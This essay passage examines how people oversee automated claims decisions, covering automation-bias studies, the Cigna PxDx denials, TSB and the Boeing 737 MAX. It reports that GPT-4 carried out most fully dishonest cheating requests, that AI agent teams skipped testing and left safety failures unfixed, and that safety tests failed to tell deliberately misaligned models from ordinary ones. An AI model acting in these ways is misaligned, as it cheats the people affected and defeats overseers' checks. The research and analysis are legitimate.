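Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The reduction was larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the accountant did not cause delays. This makes sense, because an incentive to bargain harder is of little use to an officer who can't get a purchase approved on time.

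The experiment shows that a second approval can cost more than it saves when the second approver is slow, not that junior officials have better judgement in general.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment for non-specialists, warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job. It favours rigorous audits after the purchase over elaborate checks before it. Auditing afterwards suits printer ink, because an auditor can look up the price a year later, but it suits the refusal of an elderly customer's boiler claim much less well, since by then she would have spent the winter without heating.

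### What a distant approver can use

Evidence from banks also supports both sides. *How organizational hierarchy affects information production* (2019) examined a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that gained more layers of hierarchy rationed credit, standardised their contracts and made loans that performed worse. But hierarchical branches did better where corruption was high, much as the economic theory of delegation predicts when delegates' interests differ sharply from their employer's.

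Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, looked more closely at what approvers do with a file. They studied all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer visited each firm, interviewed its managers, scored it from 1 to 7 on things such as management quality, and collected figures from its audited accounts. The bank's manual set in advance which of five levels would approve the loan, so the officer could not choose the approver. Loan officers approved 27% of the loans themselves, and another 37% went one level up.

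Approvers at the top three levels gave more weight to the accounts and less to the loan officer's impressions. The difference remained when Liberti and Mian compared loans that the same officer prepared for different levels, and when they allowed for the characteristics the bank used to assign loans. It was greatest for the most subjective scores, such as those for management and competitive position.

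Rank was probably not the main reason. People seem to trust a colleague's opinion more when they know the colleague. The change came suddenly at the third level, and officers at the second level always worked in the same branch as the loan officer. At the third level, 17 approvals came from the loan officer's branch and 37 from elsewhere, and approvers in the same branch relied more on the loan officer's impressions. Approvers also discounted those impressions less when the loan officer had been at the bank for at least seven years.

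However, Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at low and high levels. Argentina's 2001 crisis makes defaults a poor measure of the quality of the original decisions, and the data exclude rejected applications. The study shows that distant approvers decide differently, but it doesn't establish that their decisions are worse.

An AI summary could create the same kind of distance for Hughes even if he sits beside the handler who took the customer's call. The handler might think the customer sounded confused about which room had flooded. If the system shows only the policy terms, the repair estimate and a confidence score, Hughes never learns of the confusion. The insurer could keep the handler's unedited note on the screen and encourage Hughes to ask her about it.

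### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it if she thinks her subordinate is better informed and wants roughly what she wants, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she keeps the formal right to decide. An overloaded boss loses control in the same way, because she has no time to learn enough to disagree.

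Their model also applies, with some simplification, to Hughes and the claims system. Let *B* be the value of the best decision on a claim and *E* the chance that Hughes works out that decision for himself. If he doesn't, he accepts the system's recommendation, which on average delivers a share *α* of the value. Working things out costs him effort *g*(*E*), which rises faster and faster as *E* increases. The net value of his work is:

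*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *α* × *B* − *g*(*E*)

If he properly investigates one claim in five, *E* is 0.2 and the system in effect decides the other 80%, although his name is on every decision. The written delegation gives him formal authority over every claim, but it cannot raise *E*.

Raising *E* slightly adds value at the rate (1 − *α*) × *B*. This is a tenth of *B* if the system's recommendations deliver 90% of the possible value, and a hundredth if they deliver 99%, so Hughes has a tenth as much reason to check the better system. An approver who stops reading may be responding sensibly to software that is nearly always right, so telling him to be more careful is unlikely to change much. Hughes also bears only a small part of the loss when a customer gets the wrong settlement, which gives him even less reason to check than the formula implies.

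The problem is worse with software than with a human subordinate, for two reasons. First, a subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing, whereas an AI system may produce a fluent recommendation whether or not it has the facts. Second, their main argument for giving a subordinate formal authority fails for software. They argue that a person has more reason to find things out if he knows his boss won't overrule him, but the claims system won't investigate a burst pipe any more thoroughly if Hughes defers to it.

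To have real authority, Hughes needs some information that does not come through the system, such as the plumber's report, photographs or a telephone call to the customer. A second page of explanation from the same software does not count, because it may repeat the original mistake. The missing scaffolding is harder to catch, because Hughes could read the whole file and still accept the price unless he knew what scaffolding costs.

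### Professionals with a wrong recommendation

Early experiments on this question mostly used members of the public. In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online workers predicted how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. They made worse predictions than a statistical risk score even when they could see the score, and they could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own. But these workers had no legal training and nothing at stake, so the result may be weak evidence of how well an experienced team leader would judge.

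Doctors are a closer comparison. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half the doctors correct recommendations for all six cases, and put mistakes into three of the six for the other half.

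Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 85% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73%. Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the harm done by bad advice, not whether doctors would do better without AI advice. The trial was also small. Still, the doctors were qualified and recently trained, and half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, so they had many chances to become suspicious. Hughes might see three wrong recommendations among 60, and would have much less reason to expect another.

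AI can also make professionals more accurate. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a purpose-built AI system. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%. An insurer that withdrew its AI system because people sometimes accept its wrong recommendations could therefore end up with more mistakes overall.

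In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Their estimates improved overall with the advice, but in 7% of cases an expert replaced a good estimate with a bad one after seeing the advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them more serious.

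Many critics of human approval would expect hurry to have a stronger effect than this. But the experts made one kind of estimate from one image, while a team leader has to compare several documents. Having other work to do may matter more than a short deadline. In an older flight-simulation experiment, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers watch an automated system for failures. The volunteers did this well when it was their only task, but missed many more failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Hughes also has a team to run, and the insurer should count that work when it decides how many claims he can approve.

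Long use of AI may also weaken the skill an approver needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28% of examinations before the introduction and 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a team leader who judged roof claims well in January could judge them less well by December, and his old test result would be weak evidence of his current skill.

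### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims in bulk. A process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the billed test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents.

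That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes a claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. One former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said it took ten seconds to do 50. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patient's records.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and the test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because it did not consider the test medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

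In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctors had formal authority and the people who wrote the list had real authority. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve damage test to the list. It had been paying for the test without review, and its officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. They added the test, and that decision affected those patients far more than a doctor's later 1.2-second review.

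Cigna (2023) called the media coverage inaccurate and said that PxDx speeds up payment for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna says there are about 50 such procedures and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the process. It says that refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims and that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused bill with a corrected code. Cigna adds that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to refuse them. It also denies that the process involves algorithms or AI, describing it as simple sorting technology that matches codes.

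Some of this is consistent with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims in the process, Cigna would have paid the other 4.7 million. But a high rate of payment doesn't show that the refusals were right, and Cigna does not explain in its statement what a doctor can review in about a second. It makes little difference here whether code matching counts as AI, because the doctor would be in the same position if a neural network had produced the list of refusals. A more capable system might make fewer mistakes than a list of codes, but a doctor would probably find its reasons harder to check.

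In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients suing Cigna in federal court in California accuse it of using PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In spring 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to refile them with more facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to challenge PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

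The judge let at least some plaintiffs proceed with other claims, for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interests of a health plan's members). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links this decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care is necessary. An insurer that promises its customers human review should therefore expect a court to ask what the human did. At that stage, the judge was deciding only whether the allegations could go forward, not whether they were true.

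A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, would give them until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that point continuing until March 2027. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

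### Conditions that help people judge

The most obvious remedy is to give each approver fewer cases. At 1.2 seconds each, nobody could exercise judgement, whatever their training. The experiments do not show how many claims an approver at a household insurer can safely handle, so the head of claims has to find out by testing. She could have team leaders review the same set of old claims at five, ten and fifteen minutes each and see when they stop catching more errors. If they catch hardly more in ten minutes than in five, Hughes needs better information rather than more time.

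Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer has a more mixed record. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. In Everett and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who gave their opinion first did slightly worse than those who saw the AI's opinion first, though the difference could have been due to chance. Judging first seems to make people more likely to reject both bad and good advice. It makes most sense where the system is unproven or a wrong answer could do serious harm.

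Withholding the recommendation until the approver has decided is also a good way to find out whether he is still thinking for himself. Suppose Hughes decides 240 claims in four weeks, and the software hides its recommendation on 40 of them, chosen at random, until he has entered his own figure. He differs from the system on eight of the 40, or 20%. On the other 200, where he sees the recommendation first, he changes only four, or 2%. If he judged both groups in the same way, he would have changed about 40 of the 200. He has evidently been deferring to the system, and an experienced handler can review the eight disagreements to see whether that was wise. Deciding the 40 claims unaided also keeps him in practice, which matters if the Polish doctors really did lose some of their skill.

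Practice on known errors helps as well, though not completely. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them met wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could fail. Those who had met failures checked its advice more thoroughly later, but still not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and were misled anyway. The yearly test on version 4.2 should therefore include the mistakes the system actually makes, such as prices that omit scaffolding, and the head of claims should not treat a pass as proof that Hughes will catch them on a busy afternoon. (Planting errors in his ordinary work would be a harder test.)

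People also need to be able to overrule the system without suffering for it, and even a little extra work can discourage them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 online participants check an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The participants were not professionals, but claims software often has the same flaw. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and changing it means filling in six boxes, Hughes will change fewer of them. The insurer could ask for one line of explanation for either choice.

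A threat to someone's job is a stronger deterrent. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) describe Debby Day, who reviewed requests for treatment at Cigna for nearly 15 years, in work separate from PxDx. She found wrong names, body parts and diseases in files nurses prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the file and avoided an almost certain refusal. By her account, her managers were not interested in such mistakes. They put her on a performance improvement plan and told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

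One doctor's account doesn't establish how Cigna treated its other doctors, and nurses, not an AI system, made the errors she found. But a team leader who corrects an AI system's mistakes will also look slow beside a colleague who accepts them. If the head of claims compares them only on claims decided per hour, she will reward the colleague who accepts the mistakes. She should count time spent on justified corrections as part of the work, and when Hughes reports the same fault three times, she should raise it with the supplier so that he doesn't have to keep finding it.

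## Whether retained responsibility works in practice

Peter Hughes can report a faulty price three times, but only the head of claims can make the supplier correct it. Leaving her responsible is supposed to ensure that she does, because she will have to answer for the result. Some regulators want to rely more on this kind of responsibility. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, thought overall accountability mattered more than having a person in the loop. Her responsibility can protect customers only if it changes how she behaves and the reports she receives contain enough information for her to act in time.

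### Who takes the blame

Laboratory experiments suggest that people who delegate an unpopular decision escape much of the blame for it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth about $2.40 apiece, to divide. The student in charge could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair split that gave him and a second student nine points each and the other two one point each.

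In some sessions, the student in charge could pass the choice to the second student, who could not refuse it. In some sessions, one of the remaining two students could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. In another variant, the student in charge could pass the choice to a computerised die.

| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the student in charge | Average points taken from the second student |
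|---|---|---|
| The student in charge | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second student | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Of the students in charge, 17% delegated the choice when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating earned them 5.93 points on average, about a point more than making either choice themselves. Over ten rounds, delegation became more common, and the students who could punish did not learn to blame the person who had delegated.

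Delegation mostly changed who took the blame and did not make unfair results more common. Where punishment was possible, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split when the student in charge had to decide, compared with 39% when he could delegate.

Results can get worse when people choose their own delegates. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less from the agents, often close to nothing, because participants tended to hire the agents who gave least. A head of claims who wants lower payouts could similarly promote the team leader with the lowest settlements, without ever telling anyone to underpay a customer. An investigator should therefore ask why she chose her delegates as well as whether they were competent.

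None of these participants had a duty to oversee the person who decided for them. The experiments show why an organisation needs a rule that keeps the senior approver responsible, but they don't test whether such a rule works. The result with the die also raises a problem for human approval. If software is more like a die than a colleague, a manager who lets it settle claims alone may keep more of the blame than one who has Hughes sign each settlement. A manager would then have a selfish reason to keep Hughes as a moral crumple zone, even if he caught no errors.

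### Setting a goal for a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported their own rolls, and others instructed a machine to report for them in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
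|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More people asked for cheating when they had to specify it less precisely. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between instructions for a person and for a machine. However, the language model GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests in the die game, while human agents carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

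These participants could gain at most 60 cents, and nobody could catch them. Some may also have thought they were allowed to set the dial however they liked, because the experimenters had supplied it. The effect probably depends on what people stand to gain, since *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite for a game in which everyone may lose unless the group contributes enough to a common fund.

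An insurance executive who would never tell the claims software to cheat customers might well ask its supplier to tune it to reduce the average settlement by 5%, and leave the supplier to work out how. Hughes would then see lower recommendations without knowing that anyone had asked for them. The written delegation should therefore record the goal the insurer gave the system and who chose that goal. Köbis and colleagues found that the best safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, although it usually did not stop all of it. For claims, such a ban might forbid the system to recommend less than the full cost of a covered repair.

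### Naming someone to look after the whole

Responsibility can also get lost when nobody has anything to gain. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set two goals that no software could meet together: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each coding agent.

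The teams generally built cheaper software than single agents did, but it missed more patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams ran the finished system on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences in behaviour accounted for 84% of the gap.

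Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, increased the share of caught cases by an average of 26 points. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification increased it by 32 points, and only this combination worked reliably. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not close the gap. Requiring agents to escalate any concern to the manager agent did not close it either, perhaps because an agent that never ran the whole system had no concern to escalate.

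The agents in the study had no careers to protect or bonuses to win, so the study shows that dividing up work is sometimes enough to make a team neglect the overall result. We can't infer from it how much a safety lead would help people, who get tired, fear blame and sometimes resent being checked. The researchers tested only Claude models, and the gap between teams and a single agent varied a great deal by task. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse. Catching more sepsis also meant treating more patients, so the safer software cost more to use.

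Even so, the claims office has the same weakness, because each of the eight team leaders sees only their own claims and the escalation rule depends on one of them noticing something. The head of claims could name one person to examine settlements across the whole office and let that person stop the system without asking her first.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Regulators have punished a senior manager for trusting a supplier too easily. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the UK bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services began to fail almost immediately. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority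 (FCA) fined it a total of £48.65 million.

In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. He had been responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, a sister technology company that built and ran the platform. Abarca had headed SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the assurances he relied on. On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote that it felt comfortable the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. Three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready, and it expected the fourth to do so. Most of these assurances came with a list of outstanding work.

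On 17 April, Abarca told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter, so members could not see that parts of it described what SABIS expected to happen rather than what it had already done.

The PRA's criticisms make it fairly clear what reasonable steps would have been:

1. Reassess whether SABIS could do the job after the services it had already launched ran into problems.
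2. Find out whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically or just collected them.
3. Ask for a new confirmation once the outstanding work was finished, before the bank decided on 18 April to go ahead.
4. Investigate further before assuring the board, and give it the letter.

Abarca could have done all of this without testing the platform himself. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it noted that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier launch date. It found that he had breached Conduct Rule 2, on compliance with regulatory requirements, rather than Rule 3, on delegation. But the reasoning readily applies to the head of claims. If a supplier calls a new price list "a routine data update", she has only the supplier's opinion of the change and no evidence of how it affects settlements.

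The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, a little over a tenth of a year's income. Most managers would probably fear losing a senior career more than losing that sum.

Such cases are also rare. Linklaters described the enforcement action against Abarca as the first against a senior manager for breaching the senior manager conduct rules, seven years after the regime began. The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. According to JD Supra, that was only the third successful action against a senior manager under the conduct rules, and the second to deal with reasonable steps. The head of claims therefore has few decisions that show what regulators expect. The low number of fines doesn't prove that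 the regime has failed, because the threat of one may make managers take more care.

Neither case involved AI, and no penalty against a senior manager over an AI system appears to have been published yet. Addleshaw Goddard gives an example of how difficult such a case could be. A manager approves an AI tool after a successful trial, knowing that it may sometimes fail in ways nobody can prevent. The tool then gives 95% of customers the same result as before in two days instead of a month, but seriously harms the other 5%. The firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but thinks this could be disputed. The outcome would presumably depend largely on how soon she learned about the harm and what she did next.

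### What a useful report contains

The head of claims can find out quickly only if somebody counts the right things. Hughes's monthly report covers only his own claims. A fuller report for the whole office would look like this:

| What to report | Detail needed | A sign that something may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes | Claims decided by each person, and the time spent on each | Someone approves 30 claims in the last hour of a Friday |
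| Overrides | Recommendations changed, by type of claim and direction | Team leaders often lower a recommendation but never raise one |
| Escalations | Number, reason and time spent waiting | One team leader sends nothing up for two months |
| Near-limit cases | Claims within 10% of a money limit | Claims bunch just below £25,000 |
| Reversals | Decisions changed later, by the month of the original decision | Reversals rise for roofs but not for other claims |
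| Model changes | Every change to the software, data, settings or goal, with test results | A change has no test result beside it |

The last row helps her interpret the others. A rise in reversals after a storm has several possible explanations, but if it begins on the day the supplier replaced a price list, she can check that list first. The claims software should produce these figures from its records, so team leaders don't have to report on themselves.

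Reversals arrive late because a customer may take weeks to complain and the insurer may need several more to answer, so a fault in January might not appear until March. If the head of claims groups reversals by the month of the original decision, she can at least avoid blaming March's staff for January's mistakes. Reversals also exclude people who never complain, as the Robodebt figures did, which is the main reason she also needs to check files at random.

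TSB's experience suggests that the report should also separate what has happened from what somebody expects. The head of claims can check "The supplier has tested the new prices on 200 old claims and found two errors", but not "The supplier is confident in the new prices". The report should also record what she asked and decided, so that she follows up and an investigator can later see that she did.

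### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the head of claims has an experienced handler recheck 60 randomly chosen settlements, and the handler finds nothing wrong. The head of claims can conclude that errors are probably not very common, but not that there are none.

If a share *p* of all settlements is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5% wrong and 60 checks, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A clean sample would therefore be a surprise if the error rate were 5% or more. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible, she sets the formula equal to 0.05:

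(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random checks with no errors | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence | Time at 10 minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5 hours |
| 60 | About 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 50 hours |

The office settles about 1,900 claims in four weeks, so a clean sample of 60 is consistent with more than 90 wrong settlements. If the sample contains one error, the head of claims would need 93 checks, not 60, to support the same limit of 5%. She should choose the sample size in advance, because a handler who keeps checking until the results look good will eventually get the answer he wants.

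A sample of all claims also gives little information about any rare kind of claim. If one settlement in 20 is a refusal, a sample of 60 will contain about three refusals. Even if all three are correct, she can rule out only an error rate above 63% among refusals. Since a wrongful refusal can do the most harm, she should sample refusals separately, and in a bad month have someone check them all.

The arithmetic assumes that the handler catches every error in the files he checks. If he catches only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). At *d* = 0.5, a clean sample of 60 supports an error rate below 10%, not 5%. The head of claims therefore needs to know what share of errors her checkers catch, and she can learn that only from files whose correct answers she already knows.

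### Planting errors

Airports have the same difficulty. A screener who lets a thousand bags through may have judged them all correctly or may have missed a knife. Many airports therefore use software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener presses the alarm, the software reveals that the image was a test. Otherwise, it records a miss.

The planted images also give screeners something to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If Hughes's software is good, he is also looking for something rare, because most of the recommendations he reviews are right.

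Inserted images test only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered searches and body scanners. An insurer can use both kinds of test. Its software could replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones, and someone outside the office could occasionally submit a complete invented claim.

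Suppose the software plants 20 wrong recommendations among Hughes's claims in a month and he catches 13, or 65%. With so few tests, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the head of claims shouldn't rank him against a colleague who caught 15. The combined result for eight team leaders, with 160 planted errors, would be much more reliable.

She can also use the result to estimate how many errors nobody found. If team leaders catch 65% of planted errors and corrected 26 real ones in the same month, there were probably about 40 real errors, of which about 14 reached customers. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Leaving the scaffolding out of a settlement is a fair test because it is harder to spot than a missing nought. The software must also restore the right recommendation before any payment or letter goes out, and staff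 should know that tests happen, but not when.

AI developers have tested their own safety checks in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. A developer that had run those tests only on its ordinary models would have seen reassuring results and had no way of knowing that misaligned models could produce them too.

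### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The longest test of retained responsibility comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new type of airliner meets its safety rules, and the law lets it delegate much of the checking. Since 2009 it has delegated this work to a unit inside Boeing, staffed by Boeing employees who act for the FAA when they decide whether a design complies. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

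The FAA kept some of the work at first and delegated more as the project went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to a timeline the Department of Transportation's inspector general published in 2020.

The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI, and could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. Boeing first designed it to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and a false reading from one sensor could activate it. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change. FAA test pilots and their colleagues knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots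 needed said they did not.

Other warnings stayed inside Boeing. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, while safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents in this role perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

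MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. By then the FAA, as the senior approver, had the information and the power to act, but it had not decided in advance what level of risk would make it ground an aircraft. The head of claims should also decide her own stopping point in advance.

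In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him, so here too it proved easier to penalise the organisation than an individual.

In December 2020, Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers but did not end the practice. The FAA must now approve each member of the manufacturers' units that do this work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It can also fine managers who interfere with a unit member's work.

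These reforms dealt mainly with design, and the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

Delegates were also still under pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery date, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply. But the FAA did learn of this case, and ten years earlier it might not have.

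None of this shows that the FAA should do all the checking itself. It delegated throughout 2009 to 2024, one of the safest periods in US airline history, and it has never had enough engineers to replace Boeing's. In 2025 it renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years, to mid-2028, instead of the usual five.

That September the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power the agency had taken away after the crashes. Boeing issues them in alternate weeks, and FAA inspectors issue them in the others. The FAA can now compare how many faults each group finds, a comparison it lacked in 2016. If its own inspectors regularly find more, it will have good reason to take the power back.
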